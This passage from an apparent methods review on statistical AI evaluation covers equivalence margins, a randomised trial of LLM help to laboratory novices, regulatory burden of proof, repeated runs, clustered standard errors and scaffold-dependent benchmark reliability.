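*Safety Under Scaffolding* justifies its 2-point margin as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy. It also acknowledges that the significance of a fixed margin depends on the score. A 2-point drop doubles the failures of a system that behaves safely 98% of the time, but increases them by only one fifteenth for a system that does so 70% of the time.

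Passing a margin chosen after the results are known is weak evidence that an effect is absent, because the margin can be chosen to fit the data. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on the internal activations of tool-calling models, tested five differences against a 7-point margin suggested by a reviewer. All five passed, even with 98% intervals to account for the five comparisons. The paper labels the result exploratory because the main outcomes were already known and nobody had independently established that a 7-point difference was negligible.

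*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which tests what language models can report about their own computation, instead gives the smallest margin at which its data would pass an equivalence test. At the 5% level, this margin is the size of the observed effect plus 1.645 standard errors. Readers can compare it with their own limit for an acceptable effect. This is a good way to report any null result, although a regulator should still fix its limit before seeing the margin.

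Margins can also add up over time. If a developer compares each release only with the previous one and allows it to be up to 3 points worse, ten releases could pass while the total harm rises by almost 30 points. Comparing every release with the same reference system prevents this.

### Language models and laboratory novices

Some people fear that language models could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this concern in a physical laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. In one group, 76 people could use the internet but not language models. In the other, 77 people could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

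The participants worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were harmless substitutes. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in. The *primary endpoint*, the main outcome chosen in advance, was completing all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

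Four of the people with language models (5.2%) completed them, compared with five of those without (6.6%). The difference was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −9.9 to +6.9.

Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 40.4% and 18.8%, a gap that about 75 people per group would detect with 90% power. The tasks proved much harder than expected. At the observed baseline of 6.6%, the smallest rate in the other group that the trial could detect with 80% power is about 20%. The variances of the two groups add up to 0.066 × 0.934 + 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.222, which gives a standard error of √(0.222/76.5), or 5.4 points. The trial used a one-sided test, so the smallest detectable difference is (1.645 + 0.84) times the standard error, or 13.4 points. The trial could therefore reliably detect only a tripling of the completion rate, or slightly more because it used Fisher's exact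 test, which is more conservative with small counts. This calculation uses the observed baseline but not the observed difference, so it isn't circular like the retrospective power figures criticised earlier. Hong and colleagues estimate a power of 36% for a doubling of the odds of completion.

The trial does support some negative claims. The interval excludes the 21.6-point gain that Hong and colleagues planned for and the 15-point gain that experts and skilled forecasters predicted in a companion survey. The trial would have passed a non-inferiority test with a margin of 10 points. A member of the trial team reports, in an account published by the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

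However, the result would have failed the test with a margin of 5 points, and it looks less reassuring as a ratio. The completion rate with language models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore can't exclude a doubling, which would be serious if what matters is how many people in the world could do this work. The abstract's conclusion that the models "did not substantially increase" completion is fair only if "substantially" means by more than a factor of 2.6.

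Because completions were so rare, Hong and colleagues also fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks together. They estimated that language models raise success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper end matches the previous interval by coincidence.) The model gives an 85.5% probability that the true effect is positive. This suggests modest help, but the results are also compatible with no effect. The estimate uses more of the data, but Hong and colleagues chose the analysis after seeing the results, and it assumes that the effects on different tasks are related.

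The group with language models also did better at cell culture, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3% in the other group, and was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Those 21 steps are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because a person who is ahead at one step of a task is likely to be ahead at the next. Still, anyone claiming that the models gave no help would have to explain these results.

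The trial also can't show what effect newer models have, and no published laboratory trial appears to have repeated the test with 2026 models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026) instead reanalysed the participants' conversations and notebooks. In the original coding, 56 people with language models had requested the correct materials for the cloning task but only 12 succeeded at it, so their main problem seemed to be a lack of practical skill. The reanalysis found that many had requested wrong materials along with the correct ones. Only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 successes out of 29 is a respectable 41%. Bad advice from the models was partly to blame, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. This is a reason to expect more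 help from newer models, but it doesn't measure how much more people would complete with them.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* offers a starting point for choosing the margin in a repeat trial. Its forecasters associated a fivefold gain in a future trial with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The 2025 trial excludes a fivefold gain for the models it tested, but a regulator who would not accept a doubled risk needs a margin well below fivefold. The link between the gain and the risk is also only a forecast.

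### Who bears the burden of proof

Suppose a regulator considers a 3-point rise in harmful behaviour unacceptable. It could approve a new system unless the test shows a significant rise, or approve it only if the test rules out a 3-point rise. The table gives the chance of approval under each rule, with 15% disagreement and a one-sided false positive rate of 5%:

| Shared items | 3 points worse: approved unless rise is significant | 3 points worse: approved only if rise is ruled out | Equally safe: approved unless rise is significant | Equally safe: approved only if rise is ruled out |
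|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 81% | 5% | 95% | 19% |
| 400 | 54% | 5% | 95% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 21% | 5% | 95% | 79% |
| 2,000 | 3% | 5% | 95% | 97% |

With 100 items, the first rule approves the worse system 81% of the time, and the second rejects the equally safe system 81% of the time. The error rate is the same, but the choice of null hypothesis determines whether the errors harm the public or the developer. A developer with a worse system therefore gains under the first rule by cutting the test from 1,000 items to 100, while a developer with a safe system has good reason under the second to pay for a bigger test.

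This is a strong argument for putting the burden on developers, who usually choose the size of the test and profit from the release. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) adds a precedent from medicine. Early drug approvals relied on the absence of observed harm in small trials as evidence of safety, and failures such as thalidomide led to the modern requirement for adequately powered, preregistered trials. The paper argues that it is better to adopt such standards for AI before a large failure than after one.

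Some effects are very expensive to rule out. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Ruling out a 5-percentage-point rise from its 6.6% baseline with 80% power would take about 610 participants if the models gave no help, four times as many as the trial had. If costs grew in proportion, that would be nearly $8 million. If the models helped by a factor of 1.4, the number of participants needed would rise to about 3,200. A large AI company could pay for the 610-person trial, but a university group or a small developer probably could not.

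Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. METR notes that companies usually plan to release a model within days or a few weeks of finishing it, and that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. METR considers a trial for every release infeasible and proposes one roughly every six months, with quicker benchmarks in between. It acknowledges that this works only if a company can still tighten its safeguards after release and the risk in the meantime is tolerable.

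That condition seems a sensible basis for dividing the burden of proof. A developer who publishes a model's weights can't recall them, so should have to rule out the stated effect first. For a model that stays on the company's servers, a shared programme of trials is easier to defend, provided that the company keeps its safeguards if the results are inconclusive. Even without ruling out the effect, the company can deploy the model with the protections it would need if the effect were real. This is also why METR, in its account, urges companies to build safeguards before a trial shows that they are necessary.

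Even with the null hypothesis reversed, a poor study can succeed if its intervention is weak. A small sample widens the interval, but a weak intervention brings the two groups' results closer together and makes non-inferiority easier to show. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with language models never uploaded an image for the models to examine, and people who dropped out counted as failures in both groups. These features made it harder for Hong and colleagues to find the benefit they were looking for, but would help a developer trying to show that there is none. A trial with that aim should also include a group whose help is known to work, such as people with an experienced tutor. If that group did no better than the internet group, the trial could not have shown that the models were harmless.

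## Test items, repeated runs and clusters

Certifying that a new model is no more harmful than the old one can take thousands of results. An evaluator can collect them by writing more items or, usually much more cheaply, by running the same items again. But ten runs on each of 100 items give less information about a system's general ability than one run on each of 1,000. The difference depends on how consistently the system behaves from run to run.

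### The variance of a score

Let pᵢ again be the probability that the system passes item i. The score on a single run is 1 or 0, with variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) around pᵢ. The average of this variance over all items is the *variance within items*, W. Averaging K runs of each item divides the variance by K.

The pᵢ also differ from each other, because some items are harder than others. Call their variance B, the *variance between items*. The random part of a score averages zero on every item, however hard the item is, so it is uncorrelated with pᵢ and the two variances add. An item's average score over K runs therefore has variance B + W/K, and the mean over n independently drawn items has variance

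(B + W/K) / n

Adding items reduces both parts of the variance, but adding runs reduces only the second. The formula applies to generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy, the items are fixed, so B drops out and the variance is W/(nK).

Two runs per item are enough to estimate both parts, because W is half the share of items on which the two runs disagree. The earlier system always solved 60 of 100 items and solved the other 40 half the time, so two runs disagree on about 20 items. W is therefore 0.10, and B is the remaining 0.06 of the total variance of 0.16. With K runs, the evaluator estimates W by averaging p̂(1 − p̂) × K/(K − 1) over all items, where p̂ is an item's observed pass rate.

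The variance of the items' average scores includes W/K as well as B, so the evaluator has to subtract W/K to estimate B. This correction matters a lot when K is small. Wang compared two models on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, with five runs each. Leaving out the correction gave a typical error of 70% in the estimated variance, and adding more problems did not reduce the error.

Miller considers a case where pᵢ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Then B is 1/12, W is 1/6 and the total is 1/4. A second run per item halves W, which cuts the total by one third, to 1/6. Four runs per item cut it by half, to 1/8. Unlimited runs would still leave the 1/12 from differences between items, so repetition here can remove at most two thirds of the variance. Doubling the number of items also halves the variance, and takes half as many runs as repeating each item four times.

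In some tests the evaluator can remove W without repeated runs. If a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, the evaluator can read off the probability it assigned to the correct letter and use that as the score. This doesn't work when the model reasons at length before answering.

### Why a lower temperature doesn't help

The *sampling temperature* controls how much randomness a language model uses when it chooses each word. At zero, the model always picks the most probable word, so lowering the temperature seems to get rid of W without any drawback.

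Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero. Suppose the evenly spread items are true-or-false questions. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more probable answer, so it passes an item every time if pᵢ is above one half and never if pᵢ is below. W falls from 1/6 to zero, but B rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The variance of a single run is 1/4 at either temperature, but at temperature zero repeated runs can't reduce it.

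Setting the temperature to zero can also change the score. If the pᵢ are spread between one third and 1, the expected score rises from 67% to 75%. An evaluator who reports 75% has measured a different system from the one people will use at the normal temperature.

Real evaluations show a similar pattern. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that differences between questions dominated at a temperature of 0.2 and inconsistency dominated at 0.8, but the total was about the same. Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *Agentic RAG Evaluation*, compared two ways for a system to search the web before answering a question. With the search results held fixed, temperature zero cut the share of answers that changed between runs from 14.3% to 3.4%, but the standard error of the comparison barely changed, from 2.36 to 2.38 points. This is a weak test of Miller's argument, because Ning and colleagues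 estimated in a related experiment that randomness in the final answers contributed only about 3% of the variance, which left little for the lower temperature to remove.

Setting the temperature to zero may not make an agent's runs agree. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each coding agent ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The share of problems solved still varied between runs at temperature zero. For one agent the variation grew from 0.7% to 1.2%, though ten runs are too few to establish that the increase is real.

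### Sixteen models on 99 problems

Miller's assumption that difficulties are evenly spread is convenient, but the benefit of repetition depends heavily on it. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured B and W for 16 models. They collected the 100 most recent public problems from LeetCode, a website for programming exercises, and dropped one because a model returned no response. Every model attempted the remaining 99 problems five times with a detailed prompt and five times with a minimal one. LeetCode's judge marked the 15,840 programs, and only accepted programs counted as successes.

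The *intraclass correlation* is the share of the variance that results from the same item have in common:

ρ = B / (B + W)

The correlation between runs on the same item is 1 if every run on an item gives the same result, and 0 if the item makes no difference. Its median was 0.74 with the detailed prompt. On average, the models either passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems.

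With 99 problems and five runs, it is tempting to treat the 495 results as independent. This understates the variance for new problems by the *design effect*, the factor by which dependence between results inflates the variance of their mean:

1 + (K − 1) × ρ

For ρ = 0.744 and five runs, the design effect is 3.98. The *effective sample size*, the number of independent results that would carry the same information, is 495 / 3.98, or about 124. The correct interval is wider by the square root of the design effect, a factor of about 2.0. Zhou and colleagues measured a median factor of 2.05.

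The same pooled interval is too wide for accuracy on the 99 problems themselves, by a median factor of 1.96, because it treats lasting differences in difficulty as if they were noise between runs. These are the full widths of the 95% intervals, in percentage points, for three of the models:

| Model | ρ | Pooled runs | New problems | These 99 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.59 | 6.9 | 13.3 | 4.4 |
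| GPT-4.1 | 0.78 | 8.6 | 18.2 | 4.1 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 0.95 | 8.4 | 18.6 | 1.9 |

In simulations based on three of the models, the pooled interval contained the true pass rate for new problems only 60% to 72% of the time. The right method is to average the runs on each item and then treat those averages as the data.

Zhou and colleagues also ranked the models and found that 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours were unresolved at the 95% level. The small benchmark is a better explanation for this than their use of correct intervals, which is the reason they give. The same three pairs are significant even if one wrongly treats the published scores as 495 independent results per model, on separate problems for each model. That calculation ignores the dependence between runs, which makes the intervals too narrow, and ignores that the models shared their problems, which makes them too wide. The two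 errors nearly cancel for neighbouring models here.

Unlimited runs reduce the variance from B + W to B, an improvement by a factor of 1 + W/B, which Zhou and colleagues call the variance ceiling. The ceiling is 3 in Miller's example, but in Zhou and colleagues' data the median was 1.34, ranging from 1.05 to 1.71. Even unlimited runs would narrow the interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most erratic one. The ceilings hardly changed between the two prompts.

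These figures come from one benchmark at a temperature of 0.3, while studies of repeated sampling commonly use 0.6 to 1.0. W would probably be larger at those temperatures. It would also be larger on a benchmark with more medium-difficulty problems, since pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is greatest when pᵢ is one half. The programs were single answers to short exercises, so the results are weak evidence about agents that work through many steps.

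The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. If a company's server stores an answer and returns it each time, W appears to be zero however inconsistent the model is. Zhou and colleagues could not rule this out.

### How many runs per item

If items took no effort to produce, an evaluator should run each one once, because with a fixed total of nK runs the variance is (KB + W)/(nK), which grows with K. But good items take work, since someone has to write them, check the answers and make sure they haven't leaked into training data.

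Let c be the cost of adding an item and r the cost of one run. A budget of C then pays for n = C/(c + Kr) items, and the variance becomes

(B + W/K) × (c + Kr) / C

Multiplying out the brackets gives Bc + Wr + KBr + Wc/K. The first two terms don't depend on K. The third grows with K and the fourth shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal. This happens at

K = √(Wc / (Br))

Zhou and colleagues apply this formula with a ratio W/B of 0.28, from their median variances. If an item costs as much as 100 runs, the best number of runs is √(0.28 × 100), or about 5.3. The table shows what a budget of 10,500 runs buys when B is 0.18 and W is 0.05, close to those medians:

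| Runs per item | Items | 95% interval for new problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | ± 9.3 points |
| 2 | 102 | ± 8.8 points |
| 5 | 100 | ± 8.5 points |
| 10 | 95 | ± 8.6 points |
| 20 | 87 | ± 9.0 points |

The optimum is very flat. Ten runs per item are almost as good as five, and a single run is only 0.8 points worse. An evaluator therefore doesn't need precise values for the costs or the variances, and a pilot gives only rough ones. When Zhou and colleagues estimated the variance ceiling from two runs on half the problems, they missed its value on the other half by about 0.26 on average, which is large compared with the typical gain of 0.34 over a ceiling of 1.

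According to Zhou and colleagues, repeating runs becomes worthwhile once an item costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a run, because the formula then gives a K above 1. But K, the number of runs per item, must be a whole number, and two runs per item are better than one only when an item costs more than about seven times as much as a run.

The cost of an item also depends on how often people reuse it. If a team writes a benchmark for 20 models, each model bears one twentieth of the writing cost, so an item that costs as much as 100 runs adds the cost of only five runs per model. The formula then gives 1.2 runs per item, so a single run is best. A team that adopts an existing benchmark pays nothing for its items, and once it has used them all, it can only add more runs per item.

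Ning and colleagues tested this with questions from two existing datasets. They compared a search method that plans all its queries in advance with one that adapts each query to earlier results, and tried three ways of dividing about 34 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The standard error was 1.03 points with 446 questions, two searches per question and one answer per search. It was 1.18 points with 298 questions, three searches per question and one answer per search, and 1.54 points with 174 questions, two searches per question and five answers per search.

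Using more questions was therefore the best choice when measured in tokens. When measured in money, the first design was still better than the second at moderate search prices, but Ning and colleagues could not tell whether it was better than the third. Answering again from the same search results needs no new searches, and the provider charges less for text it has recently processed. An evaluator should therefore use actual prices in the formula.

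### More repeats for comparisons

Zhou's ceiling applies to the score of a single model. When two models are compared on the same items, much of the variation in item difficulty cancels, leaving only the ω² term in Miller's formula, while the run-to-run variation of both models adds up. Repeated runs can therefore help more in a paired comparison than they do for a single model's score.

Suppose two models both have the median variances above, and their pass probabilities have a correlation of 0.8 across items. Then ω² is 2 × 0.18 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.072, and the variance within items is 2 × 0.05 = 0.10. Compared with one run per item, unlimited repeats would narrow the interval for the difference by about 35%. If an item still costs as much as 100 runs, and each repeat now requires running both models, the formula gives about eight repeats instead of five.

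The correlation of 0.8 is an assumption, but Wang's measurements support the same conclusion. When he compared models question by question across many benchmarks and model pairs, inconsistent answers usually added more noise than the choice of questions. On MATH500, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from inconsistent answers. The ratio was about one sixth for two training runs that started from the same model and were tested on SWE-bench Verified. Wang calculated that, with 36 answers averaged per question, that comparison could detect a difference about a quarter as large as it could with one answer per question.

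This is largely compatible with Zhou's advice to spend the remaining budget on new problems, because the two papers mostly concern different estimands and temperatures. Wang found inconsistency to be the larger part at temperatures of 0.7 to 1, and he recommends repetition mainly for controlled experiments on similar models. Someone who wants to know how well one model writes code should add new problems, while a research team checking whether a small change in training helped should run both versions several times on every problem it has.

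### Repeats as a check on the score

Even when repeated runs barely improve an estimate, an evaluator needs them to measure its precision by computing the narrower interval for the benchmark itself. Zhou and colleagues consider this the main reason to repeat runs on their benchmark, and recommend a pilot with two or three runs.

Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, turned this idea into a method for dividing a fixed budget. They used recorded results from 16 model configurations, each run five times on 880 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. For each configuration, they aimed to estimate the average of all 4,400 results from only 1,100 of them.

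One design takes one random run of every task and a second run of 220 randomly chosen tasks, then counts how often the two runs of a task disagree. If they rarely disagree, the unexamined runs can't differ much from the examined ones, which justifies a narrow interval. The interval holds for any fixed set of results and doesn't rely on a normal approximation.

Cheng and colleagues compared this with picking 1,100 of the 4,400 results purely at random. Their intervals were narrower on average in 15 of the 16 configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. The typical squared error of the estimate fell by 87%.

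The repeats contributed little to the second figure. Random picking leaves about 24% of the tasks without any run and gives others several, so chance affects how hard the sample is. A design with one run per task and no repeats reduced the squared error by about as much. However, its interval was 1.56 times as wide as the one from random picking, because it lacked the evidence of the models' consistency that the 220 repeats provided.

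The method's guarantee covers the planned results, not new tasks. On other data it was usually worse than random picking, giving narrower intervals in only 6 of 144 conditions with agents and 27 of 528 conditions with long series of attempts. When the design skipped some tasks to make room for more repeats, its LiveCodeBench intervals were wider in every configuration. The method also needs a fairly large benchmark. In artificial data with perfectly consistent systems and about a tenth of the tasks repeated, its interval was 31% wider than random picking's when there were 128 tasks, but 34% narrower when there were 512.

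An evaluator who accepts a normal approximation can use the same repeats in a simpler calculation. If 22 of the 220 pairs disagree, W is about 0.05, and the standard error of accuracy on the 880 tasks is at most √(0.05/880), or about 0.75 percentage points.

### Items that come in groups

Items can depend on each other, as runs can. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a system that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. Medical researchers have long dealt with this problem in trials that assign whole clinics to a treatment, because patients at the same clinic tend to be alike. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients with type 2 diabetes* gives the same design effect for such trials as the one above, with the number of patients per clinic in place of the number of runs. For m items per group, the design effect is 1 + (m −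 1) × ρ, where ρ is now the correlation between items in the same group.

Suppose a safety team writes 50 harmful requests in 20 phrasings each, for a total of 1,000 prompts. If the correlation between phrasings of the same request is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, and the effective sample size is about 95. Adding another 20 phrasings of every request would double the number of prompts but raise the effective sample size only to about 98, so the team would do far better to write new requests.

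In practice, an evaluator can skip the correlation and calculate a *clustered standard error* directly from the scores. The steps are:

1. Subtract the overall mean from every score.
2. Add up these deviations within each group.
3. Square the group totals and add them together.
4. Take the square root and divide by the number of items.

Suppose a test has 40 passages with five questions each, and the system gets every question right on 32 passages and every question wrong on the other eight. The mean is 80%. The deviations from the mean sum to 5 × 0.2 = 1 for each of the 32 passages and 5 × −0.8 = −4 for each of the other eight. The squares of these sums add up to 32 + 128 = 160, so the clustered standard error is √160 / 200, or 6.3 points. The ordinary formula gives 2.8 points because it treats the 200 answers as independent, but the test contains only 40 independent results. If deviations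 within a passage were unrelated, they would tend to cancel when summed, and the two formulas would give about the same answer.

Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage, and MGSM translates the same mathematics problems into several languages. The last column divides the number of items by the square of the inflation:

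| Benchmark | Items | Groups | Inflation of the standard error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

RACE-H has far fewer questions than DROP but gives a more precise result relative to the spread of its scores. Miller concludes that Meta's published confidence intervals for its Llama 3 models on reading tests were probably too narrow.

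For MGSM, with ten versions of each problem, the inflation implies a correlation of about 0.28. The same calculation gives 0.54 for DROP, but that is probably too high because the number of questions varies between passages. *The ThRombolysis in UnconTrolled Hypertension (TRUTH) protocol*, a plan for a study of stroke patients, adjusts the design effect for groups of unequal size by replacing m with m × (1 + cv²), where cv is the standard deviation of the group sizes divided by their mean. Unequal groups reduce precision further because a few large groups largely determine the score.

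Clustering also affects comparisons between two systems. The evaluator takes the difference between the systems' scores on each item and applies the same four steps to the differences. This can reduce the inflation from clustering, because a passage that is hard for both systems hardly affects the difference. If the test has both groups and repeated runs, the evaluator can account for both by averaging the runs on each item, then adding up the deviations by group. The method is unreliable with only a handful of groups, because it estimates the variance from one total per group.

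How to group items depends on what the evaluator wants to generalize to. A claim about other mathematics problems in the same languages calls for grouping MGSM's items by problem, which gives 250 groups. If the claim is about other languages, the items need to be grouped by language, which leaves very few groups.

### When every item has to work

The advice to prefer new items applies when the evaluator wants an average. But someone who plans to let an agent issue refunds or change bookings needs to know whether it handles each of those tasks reliably, and an average can hide this.

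*SWE-agent* (2024), which introduced a coding agent, reports six runs with GPT-4 on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 software problems. The agent's score varied little, from 17.3% to 18.7%, but it solved different problems on different runs, and 32.7% of them at least once. The reported chance of solving a problem at least once in two attempts was 23.9%, which implies that two runs had different outcomes on about 12% of the problems on average, or 36 of the 300, although their totals never differed by more than four.

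The average was also less stable than the six totals suggested. Disagreement on 12% of items gives a W of 0.06 and a standard deviation between runs of √(0.06/300), or 1.4 points. The six totals had a standard deviation of only 0.5 points, so their close agreement was partly luck. Wang warns that the spread of a few totals is a poor measure of this noise and that results on individual questions give a much better one.

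*ReasonBENCH* (2025), a study of how stable the reasoning of language models is, can be misread in a similar way. It attributes only about 1% of the variance in scores to repeating a run, but this figure counts only shifts that affect a whole run. Flips on individual items largely average out over a run, and these flips probably make up much of the quarter of the variance left unexplained in the study.

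In Zhou's data, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 54.1% of the problems on average with the detailed prompt, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 53.3%. But Gemini solved only 36.4% of them on all five runs, compared with 43.4% for Claude. With 99 problems the reversal could be due to chance, but someone choosing a model for dependable results would care more about the share solved on every run than the average.

For a single item, the variance of the estimated pass rate is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/K. This doesn't depend on the number of items, so the formula for the best K no longer applies, and adding items doesn't make the estimates for existing items more precise. If the true rate is 80%, a 95% interval of ±10 points takes about 62 runs. Estimating each of 100 items this precisely takes 6,200 runs, whereas 100 runs were enough to estimate their average pass rate to within about 8 points. Detecting a fall from 90% to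 80% on one item takes about 200 runs of each version.

Five runs were enough to estimate the average, but they give little information about the pass rate on a single item. If an agent succeeds on all five runs of an item, the Wilson interval for its pass rate on that item still extends down to 57%. Zhou's finding that models passed or failed most problems on all five runs is therefore weaker evidence of consistency on any particular problem than it may seem.

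Repeated runs thus become the main expense, especially for agents. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) notes that tool-using agents behave inconsistently when they repeat the same scenario, and that each trial requires a live environment and often a second model to play the user. It proposes giving more trials to scenarios that involve payments, irreversible actions or strict policies, which the evaluator can identify before running anything. If ten of the 100 items are of this kind, running each of them 62 times and each of the others five times takes 1,070 runs, compared with 6,200 if every item is run 62 times. The evaluator can then report a pass rate for each of the ten, but only an average for the other 90.

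## Spreading effort over scaffolds, benchmarks, subgroups and graders

An agent may solve 60% of a benchmark's items with one scaffold and 50% with another. Adding items or repeated runs won't reveal this difference if every run uses the same scaffold. The wording of the instructions and the choice of grader can also shift a score. An evaluator who uses one scaffold, one wording and one grader has a sample of one of each, even after thousands of runs.

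*Generalizability theory*, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, treats every condition of testing as a source of variation. Averaging over k independently chosen examples of a condition divides the variance from that condition by k but doesn't reduce variance that comes purely from other conditions. The earlier formula for items and runs, (B + W/K)/n, is a simple case of this rule.

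### How reliable a ranking can become

The evaluator first has to decide what to rank. Suppose the aim is to rank models, whatever scaffold they run in. Let V_M be the variance of the models' true averages over all items and scaffolds of the relevant kind. Some models do unusually well on particular items or in particular scaffolds, and these *interactions* have variances V_MI and V_MS. V_E is the variance left over. If every model attempts the same n items in each of s scaffolds, the *reliability* of the ranking is

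V_M / (V_M + V_MI/n + V_MS/s + V_E/(ns))

Reliability, which lies between 0 and 1, equals the squared correlation between the models' observed scores and their true averages. A scaffold that helps every model equally doesn't change the models' ranking, so its effect doesn't appear in the formula, just as an item that is equally hard for both systems cancels out of a paired comparison.

With an unlimited number of items, the terms containing n vanish and the reliability becomes

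V_M / (V_M + V_MS/s)

This limit on reliability is below 1 whenever some models suit some scaffolds better than others. If V_MS is half as large as V_M, reliability can't exceed 0.67 with one scaffold or 0.80 with two, and reaching 0.90 takes five.

Someone buying a finished agent has an easier task, because they are ranking fixed combinations of model and scaffold. Differences between scaffolds count as signal for this buyer, and testing on enough items can remove all the remaining error.

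### Thirteen scaffolds on nine benchmarks

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applied this theory to 30,859 agent runs on 22 benchmarks. Nearly all the runs come from the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison maintained by researchers at Princeton. The following results are for those nine benchmarks and cover 54 models and 13 scaffolds. The same model at two levels of reasoning effort counts as two models.

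Rankings of fixed model–scaffold systems had reliabilities from 0.935 to 0.994. For rankings of the models themselves, the range was 0.148 to 0.841. Unlimited items would have added at most 0.097. These are the figures for five of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Items | Ranking systems | Ranking models | Ranking models, unlimited items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
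| SciCode | 65 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| GAIA | 165 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

Among these benchmarks, the number of items is a poor guide to how well each one ranks models. CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents reproduce results from scientific papers, ranks models best and has only 45 items. Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, ranks them worst despite having 300.

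The low figures don't warrant three decimal places, because each benchmark used only two or three scaffolds, which is very little data for estimating V_MS. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how similar the model rankings from two scaffolds would be. For Online-Mind2Web the estimate was 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577. The scaffolds were also not drawn at random. Most benchmarks paired a general-purpose scaffold with one that specialists had built for that benchmark. Berk and Freedman's objection to imaginary populations therefore applies even more strongly to scaffolds than to items.

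Reliability also depends on which models are being compared. If they are all about equally good, V_M is small and even an excellent benchmark has low reliability. A benchmark that once separated weak models from strong ones may be unable to rank today's leading models.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, provides separate evidence that scaffolds matter, measured in percentage points rather than the log-odds that Hardy and colleagues used. The paper reanalysed 22,198 runs of 17 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six scaffolds. Apart from shifts shared by all the models, a model's score varied across scaffolds with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. The gap between two models in a single scaffold therefore has a standard deviation of √2 × 3.5, or about 4.9 points. Even with unlimited items, a gap of almost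 10 points could be due to the choice of scaffold. The leaderboard's own intervals separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, while Messing's wider intervals overlapped for all 16.

Scores are harder to estimate reliably than rankings. An unusually easy set of items raises every model's score without changing their order, but it can push a model over a fixed limit. Hardy and colleagues found that absolute scores were less reliable than rankings on all nine benchmarks, and for several their reliability stayed near zero. A developer who needs to show that a failure rate is below a limit should therefore make the claim about a named system, including its scaffold. If the worry is what a skilled attacker could do with a model, the relevant score is the one from the best available scaffold, not the average across scaffolds.

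### Nine small benchmarks or one large one

Models also differ in which benchmarks suit them. For a claim about agent work in general, a model's special talent for one benchmark is an error, and only more benchmarks can average it out. With b benchmarks, n items in each and s scaffolds, the error variance of the ranking is

V_MB/b + V_MS/s + V_MBS/(bs) + V_MI/(bn) + V_E/(bns)

Here V_MB is the variance from models suiting particular benchmarks, and V_MBS comes from models suiting particular scaffolds only on particular benchmarks. Squaring the standard deviations that Hardy and colleagues estimated gives V_M = 0.61, V_MB = 0.27, V_MS = 0.13, V_MBS = 0.30, V_MI = 0.77 and V_E = 3.29. The table puts these into the formula for five designs, each of which takes 900 runs per model:

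| Benchmarks | Items per benchmark | Scaffolds | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 1 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 450 | 2 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 300 | 1 | 0.65 |
| 9 | 100 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 50 | 2 | 0.84 |

Hardy and colleagues carried the uncertainty of the estimates through the calculation and report a rise from 0.44 to 0.75 when the same number of items is spread over nine benchmarks. The gain from the second scaffold in the last row is more speculative. On these estimates, the reliability with one scaffold can't exceed 0.82, however many benchmarks are used. But the 95% interval for the standard deviation behind V_MS runs from 0.05 to 0.61, so that limit could be anywhere from 0.62 to almost 1.

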